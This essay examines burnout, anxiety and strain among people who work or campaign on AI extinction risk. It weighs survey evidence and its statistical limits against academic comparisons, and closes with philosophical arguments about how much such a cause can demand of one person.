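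Hunger strikes and blockades may still help indirectly. Da Rui and Fournes think that a movement needs rebels who force an issue into public view as well as organisers who build support. They also worry that people will associate the whole movement with extremists. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, and a few strikes and one trial are too few to judge either by. On present evidence, a hunger strike can get a campaigner into the news, but it demands a great personal sacrifice.

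### Why volunteers start and stop

Some volunteers say that campaigning made them feel better. For about a year from March 2023, one volunteer in Arizona donated money and helped online while growing increasingly anxious about extinction. One evening the volunteer broke down in tears over not doing enough, and decided to start a local group. Handing out leaflets was frightening at first, but almost everyone was friendly and the volunteer came to enjoy it. The volunteer later met a state representative, who drafted a bill on AI transparency after a single meeting.

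The volunteer still thinks that everyone will probably die soon, but is no longer anxious about it, only about things like giving presentations. Time may have helped as well as campaigning. The volunteer still gets depressed when not taking action, and relief that depends on staying active could make it hard to take a break.

A maths teacher who helped to found PauseAI Australia gives a calmer account. The teacher had no political connections, technical skills or money to give, but began contacting politicians in early 2025 because few people with better connections seemed to be doing it. They consider this "better than nothing", and probably the most useful thing someone in their position can do. They find progress far too slow, but some politicians seem to be changing their minds. Nothing in the account suggests that the teacher lost a job or much money.

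Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 because of internal disputes, but kept protesting on his own. That November, by Morgan's account, the group expelled another founder after he hit its leader in an argument over access to its funds. The expelled founder then disappeared, and was still missing three months later. A member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices, although the group knew of no specific threat. The remaining members spent the following months trying to work out what had gone wrong and how to look after one another better.

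Most people probably leave much more quietly. Da Rui and Fournes write that some of PauseAI's early local groups closed because one or two volunteers became busy or moved away. People who give up because they are tired, short of money or no longer convinced have little reason to announce it, so public accounts come mostly from those who stayed.

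## Burnout and chronic strain in the surveys

Researchers and campaigners who quit from exhaustion have little reason to announce it, so surveys are the main way to find out how many people are struggling. The most relevant survey had about 80 respondents in 2026, some of whom work on animal welfare or other causes. Effective altruists have also answered several larger mental health surveys, but only some of those respondents work on AI.

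### Burnout, strain and illness

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines burnout as a syndrome that results from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed" (*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, 2019). It involves exhaustion, mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition, and it applies the term only to work, so a parent who lies awake worrying about human extinction doesn't have burnout in this sense. An unpaid campaigner is a borderline case, since campaigning every evening can wear someone out much as a job does.

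Chronic strain is a looser term than burnout. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) uses it for people who still function but struggle to rest, stay motivated or keep work within limits. Doctors have no test for it and no agreed threshold for when it begins.

Generalised anxiety disorder and major depression are diagnoses with set criteria. The manual that American psychiatrists use defines generalised anxiety disorder as excessive, hard-to-control worry about several areas of life on most days for at least six months, along with at least three other symptoms, such as poor sleep, muscle tension or irritability. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest and pleasure. Both disorders must also cause serious distress or interfere with daily life.

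Suppose a woman tests AI models for dangerous abilities at a small non-profit. After nine months of urgent deadlines, she wakes up tired, sees her reports as paperwork nobody reads, and needs two days for an analysis that used to take one. She has all three parts of burnout, caused by her job. She also has chronic strain, because she answers messages at midnight and feels guilty on Sundays, though she still gets her work done.

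On a week's holiday without her phone, she sleeps well and enjoys seeing her sister. She worries about little except work, and can put that aside when she is away, so she doesn't have generalised anxiety disorder. She doesn't have major depression either, because her mood is normal on most days and she still enjoys her friends and hobbies. If she felt just as low on holiday and this went on for weeks, a doctor might well diagnose depression.

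According to Healio's *WHO adds burnout to ICD-11* (2019), clinicians should rule out adjustment disorder (a strong reaction to a stressful event), other stress disorders and anxiety disorders before they call something burnout. People filling in an online survey can't do this for themselves, so some who report burnout may have an undiagnosed illness, and others may just be tired.

### The 2026 survey

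Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking recruited people through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The invitation was for anyone who worked, or had worked, on problems such as existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health or nuclear safety. The anonymous survey took about 5 minutes, or up to 15 with the optional sections.

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some skipped sections and others dropped out. Most were about 25 to 45 years old and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They went through a list and ticked the difficulties they had experienced. The last column of the table gives the range of sampling error assuming 80 respondents, roughly the number Rodriguez reports.

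| Difficulty or effect | Share of respondents | Range with 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 49–71% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% | 18–38% |
| Fear of death | 22% | 13–31% |
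| At least moderate harm to their effectiveness | 52% | 41–63% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 34–56% |

Imposter syndrome is the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job, or of having got it by mistake. Fear of death could mean fear for oneself, for loved ones or for other people. The median respondent ticked six difficulties. One respondent wrote that the need in the world was effectively unlimited, so they almost never felt they had done enough for the day.

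Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few respondents met the description of generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but he gave no figure. His team appears to have used a separate questionnaire for each condition. Such questionnaires can suggest that someone is ill, but a diagnosis requires a proper assessment.

That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the 29% who ticked hopelessness or depression. Greenberg's team combined the two in one item because they often occur together, but a researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone might tick it to express that forecast, even if she isn't depressed. The 29% therefore can't be used to estimate how many people have depression.

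Some respondents wrote that their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the problem, much as the PauseAI volunteer in Arizona found. The survey can't show how many people felt better for doing the work, because respondents rated how hard it had been on their mental health on a scale that started at zero, with no option to report an improvement. A couple of them complained about this.

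Greenberg and Rodriguez recorded their interview in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the other events of a turbulent autumn. People who work on AI may have become more frightened since then, or more hopeful now that politicians have started to pay attention.

### How far off the figures could be

Even a random sample of 80 people would give only a rough answer. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For burnout this is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 80), or 5.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 70%. With 60 answers the margin would be 12 points, and with 110 it would be 9.

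These margins are too wide to support most of the ranking. Imposter syndrome came second and anxiety fifth, but with 80 answers the difference between them was only about five people. It is safer to say that the first five difficulties were common and the other four clearly less so.

The respondents also chose to take part, which could distort the results more than chance does. The invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had some were probably more likely to open it. If people who had experienced burnout were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a result of 59% would mean the true share was about 42%. But exhausted people may ignore surveys, and if they were half as likely to answer, the true share would be about 74%. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so there is no way to tell which figure is closer.

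People who had already left their field could take part, but Clearer Thinking had little chance of reaching them. Someone who burned out two years ago and now works for a bank has probably stopped reading the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose 100 people start work on AI risk, 20 of them burn out and leave, and 47 of the remaining 80 have burned out at some point. A survey of those who stayed would give a burnout rate of 59%, compared with 67% among everyone who started.

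It is also unclear how many respondents worked on AI. Greenberg and Rodriguez don't give separate results for each cause, and people working on other causes are under strain too. Scarlet Spark's *When Advocates Thrive* covers 202 people at 87 animal advocacy organisations. Of those people, 31% found their workload manageable, and 21% said someone could cover for them if they were suddenly unable to work. A few dozen respondents under similar strain could have raised the burnout figure in Greenberg's survey even if AI researchers were doing better than average.

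A breakdown by cause would be of limited help. If 40 of the respondents worked on AI, the margin of error on their burnout figure would be about 15 points either way. It would then be hard to tell whether burnout was much more common among them than among animal advocates, or no more common at all.

### What it means to tick "burnout"

Greenberg pointed out in the interview that some people use "burnout" to mean a loss of motivation, while others mean being too stressed to function. The 59% who reported "some experience" of it could therefore include both people who had one bad month three years earlier and people who had been unable to work for months.

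Psychologists who study burnout usually ask about it indirectly. Faunalytics' *Identifying And Mitigating Burnout In Animal Advocacy* describes the best-known method, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which first appeared in 1981. The general version has sixteen statements about exhaustion, cynicism and effectiveness at work. Respondents rate how often each applies to them, from never to every day, and get a separate score for each part. The woman who tests AI models would score badly on all three, while someone who is tired but still proud of her work would score badly only on exhaustion.

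Researchers call such a scale validated once they have shown that it measures what it is meant to. They check, for instance, that answers to related statements agree, that people get similar scores if they retake it soon afterwards, and that high scores go with things one would expect, such as sick leave. Because the same scale is used in many occupations, its results for AI safety staff, unlike the 59%, could be compared with those for nurses or lawyers.

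A list also prompts people to report problems they wouldn't have mentioned on their own. While 22% ticked fear of death, only about 9% mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words. About 13% wrote about loneliness or trouble with relationships, compared with 32% and 28% who ticked those items. The written answers probably understate the problem, since people tend to describe only what bothers them most. But the gap suggests that many of the ticked problems were fairly minor.

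The median of six difficulties needs similar caution, because the items overlap. A researcher who worries for a month about a late paper might tick anxiety, guilt, imposter syndrome, burnout and difficulty switching off, which would count as five difficulties with one cause. The two questions about consequences are probably more informative, because they measure how much the difficulties mattered. About half of the respondents thought the difficulties had done at least moderate harm to their work, and nearly half had considered doing less of it or leaving. Greenberg's team did not follow up to find out how many of them actually left.

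### Effective altruists in general

Much larger surveys have asked effective altruists whether the movement has been good or bad for their mental health. The *EA Survey 2022*, a general survey of the movement, was completed by 3,567 people. Sleegers and Moss (2023) found that 36.8% of respondents thought their experience of effective altruism had improved their mental health. Another 36.0% reported no change, and 16.4% thought it had made their mental health worse, including 2.8% who thought it had made it much worse. The rest weren't sure.

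The results were much the same in 2024, when 2,078 people responded: 36.9% reported an improvement and 14.3% a decline. Heavily involved people were more likely to report a change in either direction. Among them, 39.9% reported an improvement and 18.3% a decline, compared with 32.9% and 8.9% of less involved people. The average effect was almost identical in the two groups. People who work full-time on AI risk and belong to the movement are presumably among the heavily involved, so there may be a good deal of both harm and benefit among them that the average doesn't show.

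These figures look far more positive than Greenberg's, but the two surveys don't contradict each other. The EA Survey asked about the movement's ideas and community, which can include friends, a sense of purpose and a weekly discussion group. Many respondents have ordinary jobs and give money or read about the subject. A researcher could truthfully say that effective altruism had improved her mental health because she met her closest friends through it, and also that she could no longer stop thinking about work in the evenings.

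It is also hard to say whether 16.4% is high. When a reader asked what a normal result would be, Moss replied that there was no clear comparison group. Nobody seems to have asked members of a church or a political party the same question. People's memories may also mislead them. Someone who joined at 19 and is happier at 26 might have become happier anyway.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* calls the 2022 survey the largest and most representative source on the subject, but says it probably missed people who left the movement because of bad experiences. The Centre exists to support the movement, so it has an interest in good news, but here it warns about a weakness in the evidence it prefers.

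Three smaller surveys dealt specifically with mental health. None can show how common a problem is:

- *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* covers 303 people who answered in 2018. So many reported a disorder that the analysis concluded the sample was skewed. It couldn't determine whether people with disorders were drawn to the movement or only to the survey.
- *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* covers 352 responses to a survey meant for people who were already struggling. Depression and anxiety were the most common problems, which is true of mental illness generally.
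- Jennings and Grossmann (2023), in *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, report on about 187 people. The organisers had advertised heavily in groups interested in mental health.

The results of the 2023 survey were mixed. More than a quarter of respondents had a diagnosed or suspected depressive disorder, anxiety disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The most common complaint was trouble concentrating, which 55% reported. Yet 58% rated their mental health as good or better, and 70% were fairly satisfied with their lives.

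Respondents' average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 across the European Union in 2018. Jennings and Grossmann say the respondents' average is similar to those in Greece and Hungary. The gap doesn't show that effective altruists are unhappier than other people, because content people have less reason to fill in a survey about mental health. One reader noticed that women and heavily involved members were also overrepresented compared with the EA Survey.

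Rethink Wellbeing invites anyone over 18 with any connection to effective altruism to take its *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026*, "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". That wording may attract more people who are well. The results, which the group promised to publish in 2026, may help a little, but they will cover the whole movement and may reveal little about AI safety staff.

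A 2024 questionnaire asked about emotions, stress and mental health among people who develop AI, study it, work on AI policy or worry about its consequences. Its organiser promised to share a report with participants, but no results appear to have been published. Any results might have been hard to use. One commenter objected to grouping people who build AGI with people who try to make it safe, since the two may be under very different kinds of stress.

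### What therapists describe

Therapists can see how a problem develops over months, which a ten-minute survey can't show. But they meet only people who have sought help, so they can't say how many others have the same trouble. Before the interview, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Their descriptions are clinical impressions of their own patients.

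They told her that the early excitement can give way to a constant, low-level state of emergency. Patients stay alert for danger, compulsively check news sites and the social network X, and feel that they can't slow down because time is short. 80,000 Hours gives no figures for this, and Greenberg's list doesn't seem to have included it. However, the 68% who had trouble switching off may include many such people.

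Greenberg explained why checking the news doesn't make people calmer. He has a friend who is afraid of flying but flies regularly. The friend studies the weather forecast before every trip and cancels if it looks doubtful. Facing a fear usually weakens it, but this man has learned only that flying is safe if he checks the weather first, so he is as afraid as ever. Someone who reads every post about a new AI model may similarly come to feel that she is safe only if she keeps reading.

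The comparison is imperfect, as Rodriguez noted, because flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. Checking the news still doesn't protect anyone, and Greenberg guessed off the cuff that at least 97% of the time it only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. That figure is probably more accurate for an accountant who reads about AI in bed than for a policy adviser, who may need to know by the morning that a company has released a new model.

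The therapists say that some patients who have been in the field longer alternate between working as hard as they can and collapsing. A survey respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Other patients lose hope as they discover how hard the problem is, and begin to feel that nothing they do matters. Many feel cut off from friends and relatives who think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. Loneliness was less common in Greenberg's survey than in the one from Australia and New Zealand, where most respondents had felt it at least sometimes, but the questions were different.

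Patients also fall out with people who share their fears. Two friends may both believe that AI could kill everyone, but one takes a safety job at OpenAI and the other thinks this contributes to a catastrophe by helping the company build such an AI. That is harder to forgive than an ordinary difference of opinion. The therapists had patients who could no longer relate to some of their closest friends because of disagreements like this.

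Another psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety has published six short cases, altered to hide the patients' identities. In one, an anxious woman sees a therapist who treats her fear of AI as irrational, which leaves her more anxious and feeling that even a professional doesn't understand. In another, an engineer leaves a company that works on ageing because he expects AI to either solve the problem or kill everyone. He wonders whether there is any point in exercising or flossing.

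Neither of them works on AI risk, so their distress isn't a cost of the job. Two other cases are closer. A recent graduate applies to several AI safety organisations, is turned down by all of them and unhappily takes a job elsewhere to pay his bills. An undergraduate thinks about AI safety all day and neglects everything else until he burns out. At first he doesn't understand what has happened, and he becomes depressed because he can no longer work.

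## Whether the danger or the working conditions cause the distress

Among the psychotherapist's cases, the graduate whom every AI safety organisation turned down might have felt much the same after failing to get into medicine, but the undergraduate who thought about AI until he could no longer work had a problem that few medical students share. If ordinary career pressure causes most of the distress, many of these people would have suffered as much in another competitive job, and little of their distress counts as a personal cost of working on AI.

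### The case for each explanation

People who blame the danger argue that few other office jobs involve thinking every day about the death of everyone the worker loves. Workers who expect a catastrophe still expect it on holiday, and the news and their friends remind them of it. They may also feel responsible, because so few people work on the problem that even an evening off seems to matter. Changing jobs would give them a new manager but wouldn't remove the fear. One volunteer in the field felt a sadness about AI that they had not felt about animal welfare or global poverty, though they may have learned to distance themselves emotionally from those subjects.

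The other explanation is that the working conditions cause the distress. Ambitious young people compete for a few good posts, work long hours among friends who do the same, and have to prove themselves again every few months. These conditions are also associated with distress in fields that have nothing to do with extinction. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *How Work Affects the Mental Health of Postdocs*, analysed answers from 6,656 full-time academic postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate. Longer hours, more frequent overtime and greater job insecurity were each associated with a higher chance of mental health problems. Support from a mentor, freedom in how to do the work, and rewards were associated with a lower chance. The postdocs answered only once, so anxiety may have led some of them to work longer hours, rather than the reverse. They answered in the summer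 of 2020, when the pandemic may have worsened both their working conditions and their mental health.

### An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

In August 2026 a post on the forum used Spencer Greenberg's survey to argue that AI safety had a serious mental health problem. One commenter, who did not work in the field, asked an AI model for similar figures from academia and posted them in a table beside Greenberg's. Doctoral students and postdocs seemed about as anxious, lonely and inclined to quit as people in AI safety. The commenter accepted that fear of catastrophe played some part, but distrusted it as the main explanation because it is flattering, and people may prefer to attribute their distress to a moral burden rather than to poor boundaries and too many rivals.

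Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and a lack of secure jobs. AI safety has plenty of money and, in this participant's view, none of those problems, so if its staff are just as distressed, the subject itself must be the cause.

The commenter who had posted the table replied that newcomers' jobs in AI safety are at least as temporary, since postdoc contracts tend to last years rather than months. The commenter could find no census of how many people in the field have permanent jobs.

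How much of the distress the danger could explain depends on how working conditions in AI safety compare with those in academia. Suppose 10% of young adults are depressed, compared with 30% of early-career academics and 30% of AI safety staff. Academic working conditions then add 20 percentage points. If conditions in AI safety are equally bad, they explain all 20 points, and the danger adds nothing. If they are half as bad, they explain 10 points, and the danger could explain the other 10. If they are worse, something about the work, perhaps its sense of purpose, must be protecting people. This assumes that the effects add up and that both fields attract equally healthy people.

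The reply was mostly right about newcomers' job security, and right that pay varies. A MATS fellow gets free housing and a stipend that comes to $60,000 a year, only slightly more than most postdocs earned in a 2022 survey in Massachusetts. A permanent researcher at an AI company doesn't have insecure work or low pay. If the danger is the main cause of the distress, that researcher should be about as distressed as the fellow, but Greenberg and Rodriguez don't break down the results by type of job.

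### Where the academic figures came from

The AI model made at least two mistakes. In the table, it attributed an anxiety rate of 39.3% and a depression rate of 26.5% to an international survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*. Those exact figures appear in *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy* (Lo, Park and colleagues, 2024), the Massachusetts survey, which had only 117 usable responses. The paper's introduction mentions the *Nature* survey, which may be why the model confused the two. The margin of error on the anxiety figure is about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random sample of 7,600.

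The table also gave pooled rates of 24% for depression and 17% for anxiety from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021). The table attributed both rates to nine studies with 15,626 PhD students, but only the anxiety rate came from that sample. The depression rate came from 16 studies with 23,469 students.

These errors matter less than the differences between the questions. Greenberg's respondents only ticked "anxiety or worry". Lo and colleagues asked the postdocs how often in the past two weeks they had felt nervous and how often they had been unable to stop worrying. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 and counted a total of 3 or more as symptoms of an anxiety disorder. Someone who had one frightening month in 2024 would tick Greenberg's box but score zero on Lo's questions, so the 54% and the 39.3% can't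 be compared.

The other rows have similar problems:

- The table set trouble switching off from work beside the 78% of PhD students who had put work-life balance among their top five worries. Inside Higher Ed reports that this came from *Nature*'s 2019 survey of 6,300 students. In other *Nature* data, cited by the higher education site Wonkhe, only 37% named the same worry. A worry can also rank in someone's top five without being serious.
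- The academic figure for loneliness, 24%, covers only people who were severely or very severely lonely. Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022), in *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, collected it from 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin during a lockdown. Greenberg's 32% includes mild loneliness.
- In *Nature*'s postdoc survey, 51% had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. Greenberg's 45% had considered leaving or just doing less.

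Park, Sibalis and Jamieson (2021), in *The Mental Health and Well-Being of Master's and Doctoral Psychology Students*, found that 60% of their 62 respondents met the criteria for burnout, almost the same as Greenberg's 59%. But their sample was small and came from one Canadian university, and meeting set criteria is a stricter test than ticking a box.

### Figures that can be compared

Comparing results from the same validated scale is much safer. The most common one for depression, the PHQ-9, has nine questions about the past two weeks, and a score of 10 or more out of 27 usually counts as a positive result. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions. Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, pooled results on many scales from 138,446 people, nearly all doctoral students. On these two scales,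 28.5% reached the threshold for depression and 27.6% for anxiety. Surveys of young adults usually find 8 to 17% for depression and 6 to 10% for anxiety.

Even among academics, the results depend heavily on the scale and the sample. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health*, a 2025 study, more than half of about 1,225 doctoral students scored above the threshold for depression. *Investigating PhD students' wellbeing and mental health*, a 2026 study at the University of Pavia, instead counted people who had met the criteria for a disorder at any time in the past year.

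| Study | Respondents | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreisoerner and colleagues, PHQ and GAD-7 results | Early-career researchers in many countries | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| Satinsky and colleagues | PhD students, mostly in the US | 24% | 17% |
| Lo and colleagues | 117 postdocs in Massachusetts | 26.5% | 39.3% |
| Naumann and colleagues | 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin | 21% | 4% |
| *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health* | About 1,225 doctoral students | 57% | 34% |
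| *Investigating PhD students’ wellbeing and mental health* | 352 PhD students in Pavia | 18.5% (mood disorders) | 25% |

Anxiety rates in academia range from 4% to 39%, so AI safety could look better or worse than academia depending on which rate is used. The results also depend heavily on how researchers find respondents. Dreisoerner and colleagues converted all symptom scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 36 in studies that recruited whoever was easy to reach, and about 19 in those that drew a random sample or surveyed everyone. Greenberg recruited through an open invitation, which belongs in the first group.

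A better-matched comparison doesn't suggest that AI safety work is unusually harmful. Greenberg found that very few respondents met the description of generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, whereas more than a quarter of early-career academics scored above the screening threshold for each. However, the full description of a disorder is harder to meet than a screening threshold, and Satinsky and colleagues note that screening questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. Halving the academics' depression rate gives about 14%, or 11 people in a survey of 80, while Greenberg's "very few" could mean two people or nine. His respondents were probably no more likely than academics to be clinically depressed, and may have been less likely.

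Dreisoerner and colleagues conclude that the structure of academic work probably causes much of the distress, because rates differed little by age, gender or discipline. But they compared the averages of whole studies, which can hide differences between individuals. Across the 11 studies that measured loneliness, samples that were lonelier on average had very slightly less distress. Mills, Read and colleagues (2024), in *A study into the mental health of PhD students in Australia*, compared 302 individual students and found that lonelier students had more depression and anxiety, as did those with more imposter thoughts and those who fell further short of their own standards. Personal causes may therefore matter more than Dreisoerner and colleagues suggest.

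### Researchers who study distressing subjects

Mental health researchers offer a partial test, because they work in universities and study a subject that can itself be upsetting. The University of Bristol's *Do no harm* summarises a survey of more than 250 of them in the UK. Their scores for burnout and secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, were similar to or higher than those of some frontline clinicians. A few reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide linked to their work.

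The survey also found worse results among qualitative researchers, who often interview people at length about painful experiences. They work in the same universities as colleagues who analyse numbers, probably on similar contracts, so the difference suggests that the material itself does some harm. Job insecurity also had an effect, since researchers on insecure contracts got less satisfaction from helping others.

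It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A suicide researcher may hear a bereaved mother describe what happened to her son, while an AI safety researcher mostly reads arguments and test results about something that has not happened. But the suicide researcher's subject doesn't threaten her personally. Climate scientists would be a closer comparison than clinicians or aid workers, because they also study a future danger that could affect their own families.

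### Who chooses the work

The subject may also attract people who already struggle. Two-thirds of the mental health researchers had personal experience of a mental health condition, and this group had more burnout than the rest. Some had probably chosen the field because of that experience. Similarly, people who worry easily may be more likely than calmer people to take an argument about extinction to heart and start working on AI risk. Competitive fellowships may then favour perfectionists who have spent their weekends on research. AI safety staff could therefore have high rates of anxiety even if the work did not harm them.

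Studies of academics suggest that selection partly explains their distress. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found that just under two-thirds of respondents had had mental health problems at some point in their lives, though some of these may have begun during the doctorate. In a Berlin study of 222 people, 16%, or about 36, had received a diagnosis before they started. About half of that group later received another diagnosis, while 13% of the rest received their first. The same job may therefore do more harm to someone who was already vulnerable. But the group with an earlier diagnosis was small, and someone who already sees a psychiatrist is more likely to get a second diagnosis.

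Distress that grows after people join a field is hard to explain by who chose to join. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *All is not well with Canada's postdoctoral scholars* cites a Swedish study in which doctoral students' need for mental health medication rose by 40% towards the end of their programmes. These students had chosen a doctorate years earlier, so something later probably contributed, such as the work, the approaching job search or getting older.

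### When the same belief causes stress and motivation

One participant in the forum argument thought stress and motivation had a common source. People change careers and work hard because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping, and the same belief makes them anxious. So an employer can't remove the cause of the anxiety without also removing the reason for doing the job.

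Fear about AI can also worsen working conditions, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. A researcher who thinks there are three years left may work until midnight, refuse holidays and accept a six-month contract she would otherwise have turned down. A survey would then find that distress went with long hours and insecurity, and working conditions would seem to be the cause. An analyst who adjusted for hours would underestimate the effect of fear, because part of that effect comes from the longer hours that fear leads people to work.

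The belief can also help people cope. In the Voxweb interview *A quarter of academics experience symptoms of depression or anxiety*, a researcher said that more than half of academics call their work the best job in the world, partly because they feel they are helping to solve society's problems. People can find their work meaningful and still be distressed. Someone who loses faith in AI safety work may sleep better, or may feel that she gave up her old career for nothing.

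### A study that could separate the causes

A useful study would give the same questionnaire to four groups that differ in only one respect at a time: AI safety researchers on short contracts, AI safety researchers in permanent jobs, AI researchers on short contracts who don't expect a catastrophe, and AI researchers in permanent jobs who don't expect one. Participants would complete the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a validated burnout scale, and report their hours, pay, contract length and beliefs about AI.

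If working conditions cause the distress, people on short contracts should have worse scores whether or not they fear AI. If the danger causes it, the safety researchers should have worse scores on either kind of contract. If job insecurity harms frightened people much more than others, both explanations are partly right.

A study would need about 98 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in PHQ-9 scores at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is typical among PhD students (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 2² ≈ 98). Testing whether insecurity hurts frightened people more than others would take a larger sample.

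A single survey still couldn't rule out selection, since people who don't fear AI may be calmer by temperament. Repeating it every few months would help, ideally starting when people apply for their first fellowship. Rejected applicants also chose the field, so they would make a fairer comparison than people outside it, though the rejection itself may upset them.

Changes in people's lives would then help to separate the causes. When a fellow gets a permanent job, the danger stays the same but the insecurity ends. If her scores improve, her contract was probably part of the problem. An event such as the break-in at Hugging Face makes AI seem more dangerous without changing anyone's contract. If safety researchers' scores worsen in the following weeks and those of other AI researchers don't, fear is the more likely cause.

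The main difficulty would be keeping enough people in the study. At Pavia, 36.3% of PhD students responded. *Surveying the experience of postdocs in the United States* describes a survey of more than 6,000 postdocs in 2019, of whom 1,942 took part in a follow-up in 2020. At similar rates, researchers would have to invite over 800 people per group to have about 98 left in the second round. The two safety groups alone would require more than 1,600 invitations, in a field with perhaps a few thousand full-time workers. Employers and fellowship programmes would have to help with recruitment, but they should not see individual answers, or people on short contracts might hide their distress. The researchers would also need to keep in touch with everyone who left their job, because someone who quits from exhaustion and recovers in another job could show more about the cause than a colleague who stays.

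## How much the cause can ask of one person

A researcher who works until midnight because she expects a catastrophe within three years may know that the hours are making her ill and still think it would be wrong to stop. Sleep can seem a poor reason to stop when everyone's life is at stake. Philosophers use the word "demandingness" for how much a moral view requires people to give up for others, and her view could require her to give up almost everything.

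### The argument for near-total sacrifice

Her reasoning has four steps:

1. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than anything that could happen to one person.
2. If she works harder, a catastrophe becomes slightly less likely.
3. What she loses by working harder is small compared with that reduction in risk.
4. People ought to prevent great harm when they can do so at a comparatively small cost.

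She should therefore keep giving up time, money and comfort until giving up more would reduce the good she does.

The principle about preventing harm comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), a philosophical essay about refugees in Bengal. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay helped inspire the modern effective giving movement, and effective altruists often refer to it. Singer argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. He held that the same principle obliges people to help strangers thousands of miles away, even if millions of others could help and don't.

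Singer offered two versions of the duty to relieve suffering. The moderate version lets people stop when they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. The strong version, which he preferred, requires them to go on until doing more would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. He accepted that this meant working full time to relieve great suffering, though he noted that people who wear themselves out achieve less.

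The strong version is even harsher for people who work on AI risk. A famine donor who follows it can stop giving once she is nearly as poor as the refugees, but an AI risk researcher never reaches such a point. Suppose that working extra evenings for a year lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average, so she should carry on even if it ruins her own life. She would have a reason to rest only because exhaustion makes her work worse.

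Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save 8 million lives on average. One reader of Jurković's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* thought that a person could shift the outcome by at most that much, and found it meaningless when the alternatives were survival and extinction. It is more reasonable to doubt that one person shifts the outcome at all. In *thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025), the writer did not expect to lower the risk noticeably, even by becoming a first-rate research engineer within a year, because the field did not seem short of people early in their careers. MATS had more than 17 applicants for every offer in summer 2026, so somebody just as good may take the place of a newcomer who stays out.

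### Three philosophers who disagree

In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf accepts that people have endless opportunities to do good, but denies that it is always better to be morally better. A moral saint, whose every action is as morally good as possible, would spend all his time on things like feeding the hungry, leaving none for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his tennis. Wolf thinks such a life may be "strangely barren". She also thinks that wanting to be a fine cellist is a good reason to practise, and needs no moral approval. If Wolf is right, the researcher's argument could be morally sound and still not settle how the researcher should live.

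Robert Adams replied in *Saints* (1984) that the people we actually think of as saints were rarely dull and had joys that nobody else can know. That may reassure a researcher who loves the work, but not one who dreads it.

In *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams denied that a person must do something just because it would have the best results. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who has young children and opposes chemical weapons. George could get a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, would tell him to take it. Some AI safety researchers face a similar choice when a company they consider reckless offers them a job.

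Williams argues that George's convictions are part of who he is, and that a theory that treats them as one more item in a sum requires him to give up his integrity. A utilitarian can answer that people work better when they keep their principles and love their families. But this answer makes a researcher's family valuable only because it keeps her productive, which is close to what Williams objected to. Nikhil Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against Williams in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, but acknowledges that most philosophers now reject it.

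Williams's argument is less helpful to someone whose deepest commitment is preventing a catastrophe. He allowed that the projects that give a life meaning can be altruistic and require sacrifice. His argument means she doesn't have to abandon that project, but it gives her no reason to take a weekend off from it.

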